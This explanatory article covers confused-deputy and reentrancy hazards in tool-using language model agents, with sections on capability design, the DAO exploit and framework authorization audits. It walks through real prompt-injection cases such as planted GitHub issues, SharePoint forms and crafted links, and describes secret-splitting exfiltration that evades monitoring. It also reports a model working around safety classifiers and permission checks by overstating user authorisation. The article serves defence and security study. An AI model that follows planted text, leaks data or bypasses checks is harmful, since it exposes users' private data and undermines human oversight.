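# Confused deputy and reentrancy hazards in tool-using language model agents

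## Confused deputies, reentrancy and how an agent uses tools

A language model agent is a program that connects a large language model (software trained to continue text) to tools, such as functions that search the web, read a mailbox, query a database or make a payment. The model outputs a tool's name and arguments, ordinary software performs the call, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The agent normally works with the access rights of its user or of the organisation that deployed it.

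Tool-using agents face two hazards that computer scientists knew about long before language models. A *confused deputy* is a program that has more authority than the party making a request and ends up using that authority for that party's purposes. *Reentrancy* means calling a function or tool again before an earlier call to it has finished. It does harm when the earlier call has left a record half-updated.

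*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A rising share of these tools take actions. When an agent acts through a tool, the user who requested the task, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Surapani and colleagues attribute the return of the confused deputy to this separation.

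### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy said the story was nearly true, with inessential details changed, and had happened about eleven years earlier.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept a file, (SYSX)STAT, that recorded which language features people used. To let it write to that file, Tymshare's engineers gave it a privilege called "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its home directory, in this case SYSX.

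SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had home files license and the file was in its home directory. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

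The check that failed is hard to find. The operating system applied its rule correctly, since the compiler had the license. The compiler's debugging code wrote to whatever file the customer named, as its programmers intended. Hardy considers the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might well want output there. It could refuse only the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one was added.

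Hardy argues that the debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the license. To notice the problem, they would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file. The rules for opening files also kept growing. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, he needed fourteen boolean operators.

The underlying fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the license, and could not tell the operating system which one to use for a given file. It needed the license to write statistics, but should have used the customer's authority to write debugging output. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications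 soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files.

### Ambient authority, access lists and capabilities

The compiler had ambient authority, which is authority that a program can exercise just by naming a resource, without showing a permission for that particular use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world of doors without keys, which open by themselves depending on who is in front of them. File access on Unix works this way. A program calls `open()` with a file name and no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

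Most such systems use access control lists, which record who may do what with each resource. All the permissions in a system form a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every resource. Each access control list stores one column of this table. In a capability system, each program instead carries its own row, a list of the things it may use. Since the table is the same either way, many people concluded that the two designs were equivalent, and Miller and colleagues wrote their paper partly to refute this.

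Their argument depends on the direction in which references point. An access list is stored with the resource and points to users, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the resource, usually a name in a shared namespace. Knowing that name doesn't give the program the right to use the resource. The name and the right can therefore come from different sources, and the operating system brings them together only when it looks up the request. In Hardy's story, the name came from the customer and the right came from the license. A capability points from the program to the resource. It is an unforgeable reference that both identifies the resource and carries the right to use it, so whoever passes on the reference also passes on the right.

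With capabilities, the compiler would start with only one, for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass it a second capability, for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability to pass for that file, and the name "(SYSX)BILL" alone would not open it. The compiler would not need a list of forbidden names, and it could not accidentally confuse its own authority with the customer's, because it would have to choose a specific capability each time it wrote to a file.

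Modern Unix can approximate this. In *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, a separate launcher program opens the debug file with its own limited rights and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a small number that stands for an open file, so the compiler never receives a file name. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors close to capabilities but not quite equivalent, because an ordinary access list still governs the channel through which one process passes a descriptor to another.

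Removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that keeps its authorities separate, but it doesn't guarantee that the deputy will do so. A program that tries each of its authorities in turn until one works can still be confused. To avoid this, the deputy must keep track of what each authority is for, which it can do only if it knows the context in which each one arrived. An ordinary program can usually meet that condition, but it is less clear whether a language model can.

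### The agent loop

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of an agent as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

At step $t$, the language model $f$ takes the user's prompt $p$, the memory $M_t$ that persists between sessions, and the trajectory $Tr_{t-1}$, which records each earlier action with the observation that followed. It produces an action $a_t$, either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user. The software then performs the action, receives a new observation, appends both to the trajectory and calls the model again.

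Their running example is a cooking assistant whose user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and an order for the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and places the order. By the last step, the model's input contains the user's request and later choice, a recipe blogger's page, and the contents of the pantry. The user typed the request and a tool fetched the blogger's page, but both are now text in one sequence, and the model computes the next action from the whole sequence.

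Frameworks differ in how they append tool results. Of the three compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), MCPBench adds text to a growing buffer, while OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain keep a list of messages in which tool results have their own type. When a tool fails, all three pass the error back to the model as text, and the model's next turn determines whether the agent retries.

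A label on a message gives weaker protection than it appears to. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) by comparing language models with databases. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, and a developer can use a parameterised query to guarantee that the engine will never run a value as a command. A language model has no such internal division. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train a model to give instructions priority over them. This helps, but in David C's view it adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

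*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this. An attacker with no access to the agent writes something that the agent later reads while doing another person's task, and the model treats part of it as an instruction. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application.

Not every instruction from outside is an attack, though. A cooking assistant should follow the oven temperature in a recipe, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore speak of indirect prompt injection only when an instruction behind an action came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's objective. The second condition relies on an idealised judge, which they call an oracle and say real systems can only approximate.

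One of Siu and colleagues' examples conflicts with their formula for source authorization. The user asks the assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page causes it to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, though they grant that the purchase serves the user's objective. But their formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves that objective, so it allows the card payment. The example seems right and the formula too lenient, because an outsider can choose an argument of a call that the user did want.

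### Two kinds of overstepping

The same paper gives the confused deputy a formal definition of its own. Let $R$ be the set of permitted accesses. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target and

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

where $s_{user}$ is the authenticated user who started the task. In words, the user has no access to the target, the agent has it, and the agent acts. Their example is an employee who asks to see everybody's salary. The employee may not query the personnel database, but the agent may, because it does administrative work there. If it runs the query on its own permissions, the employee has obtained through the agent what the database would have refused directly.

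This matches Hardy's compiler closely. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives much the same definition and applies it to the compiler. In its definition, a user sends a request to a deputy that has a privilege the user lacks, and the deputy exercises that privilege as a result.

The formal definition requires that the user lack access, so it can miss cases of indirect prompt injection. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that summarises customer emails and encounters one containing instructions to send customer data to an outside address. The agent's user may be allowed both to read the data and to send email. If so, the definition does not apply, even though the agent has used its authority on behalf of the email's writer, a third party who had no such authority and whom the definition does not include.

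| Case | Who steers the action | Does the user have the right? | Authority that the program uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | The user, by naming a file | No | The compiler's home files license |
| Salary query | The user, by asking | No | The agent's administrative access |
| Planted email | An outsider, by writing the email | Often yes | The user's or the operator's |

Siu and colleagues define the two separately, but much of the other recent work uses the older term, "confused deputy", for both. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns towards an attacker's goal. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes the classic problem as now reached through content the agent was asked to read. The wider usage is reasonable, because the outsider uses the agent's authority roughly as the customer used the compiler's,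 but it changes what a defence has to check. Comparing the user's permissions with the target is enough to stop the salary query. The call prompted by the planted email passes that check, so the defence has to trace whose text led to the call.

Surapani and colleagues describe this with two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it may flow. A tool appears in both. For example, an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, and the mailbox is full of text written by strangers. In their account, making a sound decision about a tool call requires consulting the two graphs together.

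The outsider may also control more than Hardy's customer did. The customer could choose a file name, but the compiler's code fixed what would happen to that file. Text in an agent's input can affect which tool the model calls as well as the arguments. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the harm from it in a language model. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to privileged tools, which is safe but rather restrictive for many uses of an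 email agent.

### Reentrancy and the DAO

Reentrancy concerns timing, and the best-known case is the 2016 attack on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain platform on which people publish programs, called smart contracts, that hold and pay out a currency named ether. The DAO was one of these contracts. According to Fortune (2016), it had raised more than 150 million dollars in May 2016. On 17 June, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that somebody was draining the fund. He explained that the attacker had called its "split" function, which moved a member's share into a new fund, and then called it again from inside the split to collect the ether many times in a single transaction. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed 3,641,694 ether and described taking it as a legitimate use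 of a feature.

The trick works because paying a contract can trigger the recipient's code. *Security Considerations*, in the documentation for Solidity, a language for writing Ethereum contracts, warns that any payment from one contract to another hands control to the recipient, which can call back before the payer has finished.

Suppose a contract holds 100 and owes one depositor 10. Its withdrawal function looks up what it owes, pays that amount, and then sets the record to zero. The depositor is also a contract, and its code responds to an incoming payment by calling the withdrawal function again. The first call finds 10 on record and pays 10. Before it can zero the record, the second call begins, finds 10 still on record, and pays another 10. After five nested withdrawals, the contract has 50 left and the depositor has 50, including 40 that belonged to other people. The calls then finish,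 starting with the innermost, and each sets the record to zero, which should have happened right after the first payment.

As at Tymshare, every check passed, but here the cause was that five checks relied on an out-of-date record. The depositor was entitled to call the function and entitled to 10, so nobody used anyone else's authority.

The simpler of the two classic remedies is to update the record before calling external code. The function looks up the 10, sets the record to zero, and pays last, so a nested call finds zero and pays nothing. Solidity programmers call this order checks-effects-interactions. If the payment fails, the function aborts and the platform restores the record. Few tools outside a blockchain can undo changes this way, so a developer who uses this remedy with a payment service, for example, also has to decide what to do when a payment is recorded but did not go through.

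The other remedy is a lock. The function sets a flag when it starts and clears it when it ends, and any call that arrives while the flag is set fails. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in a security organisation's list of common contract flaws, recommends using both remedies, partly because a callback doesn't have to return to the function it came from. A lock on the withdrawal function alone won't stop a callback that enters a different function relying on the same record, arrives through another contract, or only reads the half-updated figures and acts on them elsewhere.

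Reentrancy bugs still occur, although they have long been known. OWASP's case study is GMX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost 42 million dollars in July 2025. While paying a refund, one of GMX's functions handed control to a contract the attacker chose. That contract called back into GMX and distorted the prices GMX used for its accounts. An unaudited patch had introduced the bug in 2022.

### Output re-entry and reentrancy proper

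In an agent loop, a tool's result enters the model's next input. This is better called *output re-entry* than reentrancy, because in the plain loop the tool call is over by the time its result arrives. Siu and colleagues likewise assume that each action finishes and returns an observation before the next begins. Output re-entry still resembles reentrancy in that something from outside comes back in and affects what happens next. Every agent has output re-entry, because it has to see its tools' results to use them.

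Strictly speaking, reentrancy requires a call that is still open. This happens in an agent when a tool calls the model before finishing, and the model then calls the same tool or another that uses the same records. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system built around nested requests, in which a program asks a model for code to solve a task, and that code may ask the model to handle smaller tasks while the outer request waits. The design sets no depth limit in advance, so the runtime counts the levels and offers a configurable cap. The cap addresses runaway cost, but it would not have protected the depositors above, because a cap of five levels still allows 50 to be withdrawn.

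Tool calls can also overlap without being nested. All three frameworks in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* can run several tool calls in parallel, so the formal model's assumption that each action finishes before the next begins does not always hold in practice. Two parallel calls that read and write the same record can go wrong in much the same way as nested ones.

Formal definitions of reentrancy safety exist, but the word is rare in the agent literature. *LACUNA* uses the term "nested calls". *AgentSys* (2026) uses "recursive tool calls" for further calls that a worker agent makes while handling untrusted tool output. *AgentSys* sends each of these calls to a language model, which judges whether the call fits the user's request. This check addresses authority, not half-updated records. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) studies "infinite agentic loops", in which results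 keep prompting new calls because no effective limit on turns, time or budget covers the cycle. Such a loop can run forever without any two calls being open at once.

Distinguishing the two hazards matters because a remedy for one does little for the other. Take an agent with a refund tool. Suppose a customer's message contains planted text that leads the model to issue a refund. A check on where the instruction came from, or on whether this customer may have this refund, would help. A lock on the tool would not, because no other refund is in progress. Now suppose that nobody has planted anything, but the tool pays the refund and then, before marking the order as refunded, asks the model to write a confirmation note. The model looks up the order, sees that it is not marked as refunded, and calls the refund tool again. A check on origin or permission approves both payments, because all the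 text came from trusted sources and the customer was owed the money. Marking the order as refunded before paying would have prevented the second payment.

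## Deployed agents that acted on planted text

Siu and colleagues invented their planted email to illustrate a definition, but security researchers have made real products act on planted text in much the same way. Most of the public cases are demonstrations that researchers reported to the vendor.

### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on most public repositories. An agent can read and change its user's repositories through GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using the Model Context Protocol. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an outsider could use an issue to access private code.

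An outsider posts an issue on a public repository and includes instructions in its text. The repository's owner, who also has a private repository, asks an agent to do some work on GitHub, and the server returns the text of the issue to the model. The model follows the planted instructions and reads the private repository. It then puts what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the project), which anybody can read if the repository is public.

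The attack needs no bug in the server. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works through the user's account, so the agent can also reach private data. The user was allowed to read the private repository and open a pull request, so a check of the user's permissions would have approved both steps. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs call the problem architectural. Developers can avoid the attack by checking each action before they approve it, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow".

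GitHub's closest response came in August 2025, when it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). It presented this as a way to cut off a common route for stolen credentials. The scanning doesn't stop the agent from following instructions planted in the issue, and it would miss private content that doesn't look like a credential, including the code itself. A user who had given the agent access only to the public repository would have had no private data at risk.

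### A form that anyone could fill in

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents that work with a company's data. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Capsule Security found that such an agent could mistake text in a SharePoint form for instructions. Companies may use forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and lists, to collect enquiries. An outsider typed instructions into a field, and the agent sent company data out through a channel the company had connected to it. Microsoft's built-in filter flagged the text as suspicious but did not block the action that followed, according to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*.

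The flaw's public record, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click or ask for anything. The agent used the organisation's authority, but the person who triggered it had no right to the data. This case is therefore closer to Hardy's compiler than the GitHub case is. Checking whether the person who filled in the form was allowed to see the data would have stopped the attack.

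Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale writes that the patch closed one path for data to leave but did not fix the underlying problem. Claw Times also reports that data could still get out after the patch. That report is second-hand, and the official record lists a fix but not how complete it is.

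Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce fixed the scenario Capsule had described and made human confirmation the default for agent actions that involve email. Microsoft fixed another Copilot Studio flaw within two months, but its repair appears to have been narrower. The researchers who found that flaw wrote in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that their tests suggested Microsoft had mainly trained or set a filter to catch their particular text. An attacker might get past such a filter by rewording the text.

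### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch the private data and send it out. Willison lists 17 affected products since April 2023 and says vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

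The rule fits both cases above. GitHub's server provided the whole combination by itself, since it could read strangers' issues, open private repositories and publish pull requests. In Copilot Studio, the untrusted text came in through the form and the data went out through the connected channel.

The pattern also fits EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across a company's email and documents. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of a familiar attack, in which planted text leads the model to write private data into a link's address and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone follows the link. Willison notes that the EchoLeak attack began by getting past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 2025.

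Blocking every route by which data can leave is hard because designers don't always recognise one. Microsoft let the agents in its Copilot Cowork product send email to the user's own inbox without approval, which seems harmless. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that these messages could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened such a message, the mail program requested the image, and the request could carry data to the server, including links that open the user's files without a further login.

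Untrusted content can also be hard to recognise. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the planted text sits in a link that the victim clicks. No tool fetches the text, and Copilot receives it in place of the user's own search, so a defence that trusts everything in the user's turn would miss it. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Copilot then searches data that the victim is allowed to access, and the results leak through Microsoft's Bing image search. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records that in August 2026 Microsoft patched another flaw that Varonis had found, which also involved a crafted link.

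Willison's rule concerns data theft, but an agent can do harm without leaking anything. Kale imagines a user asking an agent to summarize a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggering a password reset. Each call uses valid credentials, and the agent sends no secret anywhere. Similarly, an agent that reads invoices from strangers and can pay them can lose its user's money without access to any private data. Willison's essay also quotes a broader rule, from a paper on design patterns for agents, that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. That rule would cover payments, but it would also rule out much of what people want agents to do.

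Kale proposes that software outside the model keep a signed record of the operation the user requested, so that a tool can refuse any other operation. This would block the password reset. But the tool compares only the operation, so it would probably miss a planted change to the details, such as a different recipient for a payment the user requested.

An attacker may not need planted text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reports research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when it detects a click, without checking that a person made the click. Another extension can forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user has switched on the mode that lets Claude act without asking, this happens silently. The Claude extension is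 a confused deputy in the traditional sense, and training the model to distrust web pages would not fix the problem.

### Silent Egress

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often an agent leaks data through ordinary web requests. Their assistant automatically previewed any web page the user mentioned and had a tool for making requests. The researchers put secret data in the model's input, had the user ask for a summary of a page, and planted an instruction on that page to send the secret to a server they controlled. They measured success by counting the requests that reached the server instead of inferring it from the assistant's reply.

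The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The address led to the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction called for either one request or several, each with a piece of the secret. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, using qwen2.5:7b, a small model, on their own machine.

A request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. The assistant's reply looked normal in 95% of the successful attacks, so a safety check of the replies alone would have missed them.

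The single-request version succeeded in 238 of 240 runs, wherever the instruction appeared. Splitting the secret lowered this to 185 of 240, including runs in which only some of the pieces arrived. It also made individual requests look less suspicious. The first request contained sensitive data in 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the others. Lan and colleagues report 16% for the first three requests together, but by their own definition this can't be lower than the 26% for the first request alone. Splitting plausibly hides the theft, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

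Lan and colleagues then tested defences, with 30 runs each, on one setup in which the undefended agent had leaked every time. A firm rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) reduced leaks to 67% of runs. Tags marking the web text as untrusted made no difference by themselves, and combining them with the rule reduced leaks to 57%. A list of permitted web addresses prevented all leaks. The model still tried to send the secret in all 30 of those runs, but ordinary software blocked the request each time.

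Two filters that inspected the content of requests also reached zero. Oddly, the recorded rate of attempted leaks also fell, to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other, though a filter that sees only finished requests shouldn't affect how often the model makes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids certain outputs while such monitoring is active, but they don't describe any way the model could have known about it.

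They acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view and the system prompt contained very little. The list of permitted addresses also faced an easy test, because the attacker's address was obviously foreign. They warn that attackers can route data through trusted sites, and SearchLeak's use of Bing is a real example.

### How often current models follow planted text

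Lan and colleagues expect that larger models could do worse than theirs, because models that are better at following instructions may also be better at following planted ones. Recent tests of frontier models mostly suggest the opposite. Anthropic publishes such results in the system cards that accompany its models. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

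The table's figures from Anthropic's earlier cards are secondhand. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Fable 5 figures from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm. The figures for Opus 5, which came out between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that runs attack tests.

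| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
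| Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and failed against most in another, so a low figure for coding is weak evidence about an agent that operates a screen. The newer gains seem broad, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most in resistance to injection, across coding, computer use and browser use.

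The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 4.5, with $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because almost all attacks fail in some scenarios but succeed easily in others. This variation lowers the average risk from repeated attempts, but an attacker can look for the weak scenarios and keep targeting them.

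If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the zero for Opus 5 in browsers would still be compatible with about 2% of all such scenarios being vulnerable, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

PromptArmor and Reco, which both sell security products, have tested agents for this kind of failure and found examples. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark built on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says has not been breached in any other known benchmark. Reco tested Fable 5 in Salesforce's Agentforce by planting a false note in a customer record. The system prompt told the model to treat such records as data and to flag any instructions in them, but the model followed the note and ran a query about an unrelated company. Both companies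 have an interest in finding failures, and Reco's single example does not establish a failure rate, but it involves a recent model that had been explicitly warned.

### Whether training can fix the problem

In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. That same month, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre wrote that developers can only reduce the weakness. The Decoder article's headline, however, suggests that Anthropic may have solved prompt injection for browsers.

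These positions conflict less than they appear to. David C's argument allows for attacks succeeding at a very low rate, and later figures show that training and safeguards around the model have greatly lowered that rate. But a test can cover only the attacks its designers tried, whereas the parameterised query, his standard of comparison, also protects against inputs nobody has thought of. Willison objects on much the same ground to products advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. Opus 5 does far better than that on the published tests, but those results don't guarantee that it will stop every attack.

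The developers don't treat the problem as solved. In the article reporting its progress, Anthropic describes every web page an agent visits as a potential route for attack. According to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI observed in guidance issued in March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering used on people, and advised developers to design systems that limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. David C gives similar advice.

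If OpenAI is right about social engineering, a benchmark of planted instructions may miss part of the risk. Anthropic reports in its September card that Mythos 5.1 is strong on the injection benchmark but accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic also found that, without any text planted by an outsider, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions in internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

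The acceptable success rate for planted text depends on what the agent can do and how many people an attacker can reach. If planted text works once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who sends it to a hundred thousand mailboxes, each read by an agent, will succeed about a hundred times. That may be tolerable if the agents can only suggest draft replies, but it probably isn't if they can issue refunds, unless something other than the model checks each refund before the money goes out.

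## Agent frameworks that run tool calls without authorizing their arguments

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent loop. The framework runs each requested tool in a step called dispatch, which is a natural place to check a call, such as a refund, before it takes effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 audit of three frameworks, which found that all three control which tools an agent may call, but none checks the argument values of each call by default.

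The audit covered LangChain (with its companion library LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The auditor read the public source code of specific versions and sent an unauthorized payout request through LangChain's default dispatch, which executed it against a mock payment service. A companion demonstration covered LlamaIndex.

### A valid account number can be the wrong one

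Suppose an agent handles payouts for a merchant who has verified only one bank account. The agent reads a message that looks like a routine update from the finance department, and the model then requests a payout to a different account.

*Tool exposure* is the fixed choice of which tools the agent may call. It doesn't stop the payout to the attacker's account, because the agent needs the payout tool to do its job. *Schema validation* checks the form of the arguments, such as a string for the account and a number for the amount. It doesn't stop the payout either, because the attacker's account number has the same form as the merchant's. *Per-call authorization* checks the actual values against a rule about what this agent may do. A rule that payouts go only to the merchant's verified account would stop this payout.

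In symbols, let $\tau$ be the requested tool and $x$ its arguments. Exposure and schema validation together let a call run when

$$\tau \in T \quad \text{and} \quad x \in S_\tau$$

where $T$ is the set of exposed tools and $S_\tau$ is the set of well-formed arguments for $\tau$. Per-call authorization adds the condition

$$(u, \tau, x) \in P$$

where $u$ is the party on whose behalf the agent acts and $P$ is the set of calls that the policy permits. Both account numbers belong to $S_\tau$, but only a call with the merchant's number belongs to $P$. Hardy's compiler had a similar gap, since "(SYSX)BILL" was a perfectly well-formed file name.

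### What happens to a call by default

In LangChain, the developer gives the agent a list of tools. When the model requests one, LangChain looks up the name, checks the arguments against the tool's schema and runs the tool. A request fails if the tool isn't on the list or if an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs. LangChain doesn't compare the account in the arguments with the merchant's verified account.

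LlamaIndex also takes a list of tools from the developer and runs the one the model picks. Any confirmation step has to be inside the tool, and a tool without one runs immediately. LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* shows a tool that pauses for a person to confirm and continues only if the answer is yes.

Stripe checks the credential sent with each request from its toolkit. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, an ordinary secret key lets anyone who holds it, including an agent, do anything in the account. A restricted key carries only the permissions that the account's owner selects. It can prevent an agent from making any payouts, but its permissions apply to kinds of request and don't distinguish a payout to the right account from one to the wrong account.

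The auditor presents these findings as defaults worth hardening, not as vulnerabilities. A general-purpose library can't know which accounts a merchant has verified, which is a reasonable defence of the frameworks, but it could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer has supplied a policy. Currently, a developer who forgets the check gets a working agent and no warning. The Model Context Protocol doesn't fill this gap either. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating a policy before a call runs, and introduces an open-source toolkit that adds one.

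### Changes since the audit

The findings apply to the versions that the auditor pinned, such as LlamaIndex 0.14.23, and two of the three companies now offer more.

LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes an approval component that a developer can add to an agent. The component pauses calls to the tools that the developer lists, while unlisted tools run without review. The developer can also supply a test of the arguments so that, for example, only payouts to unfamiliar accounts need a person's approval. This is enough to build per-call authorization, but LangChain runs the test again after the reviewer answers. If the second result is that the call needs no review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. This could happen when the test depends on a record that changes between the two runs.

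LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 1.4.0 to 1 September, so the later releases came after the audit. Version 1.4.6 lets the optional approval component handle each call separately instead of in batches, and LangChain plans to make this the component's default. An agent without the component will still run every call. Version 1.5.0 added a test version of "auto mode", in which a model classifies the calls that the developer selects and blocks those it judges risky. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* lists both auto mode and human approval as optional components. Auto mode can catch problems nobody wrote a rule for, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a fixed policy.

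Stripe's current defaults go further for keys tagged "agent". According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, outbound payments and transfers, and currency conversions made with these keys are held until a designated reviewer approves them. Administrators can limit a rule to large amounts or frequent requests, make it block the action, or delete it. The auditor's payout would now wait for a person's approval if the agent's key had the tag. Stripe does not offer approval rules for payouts made with other keys.

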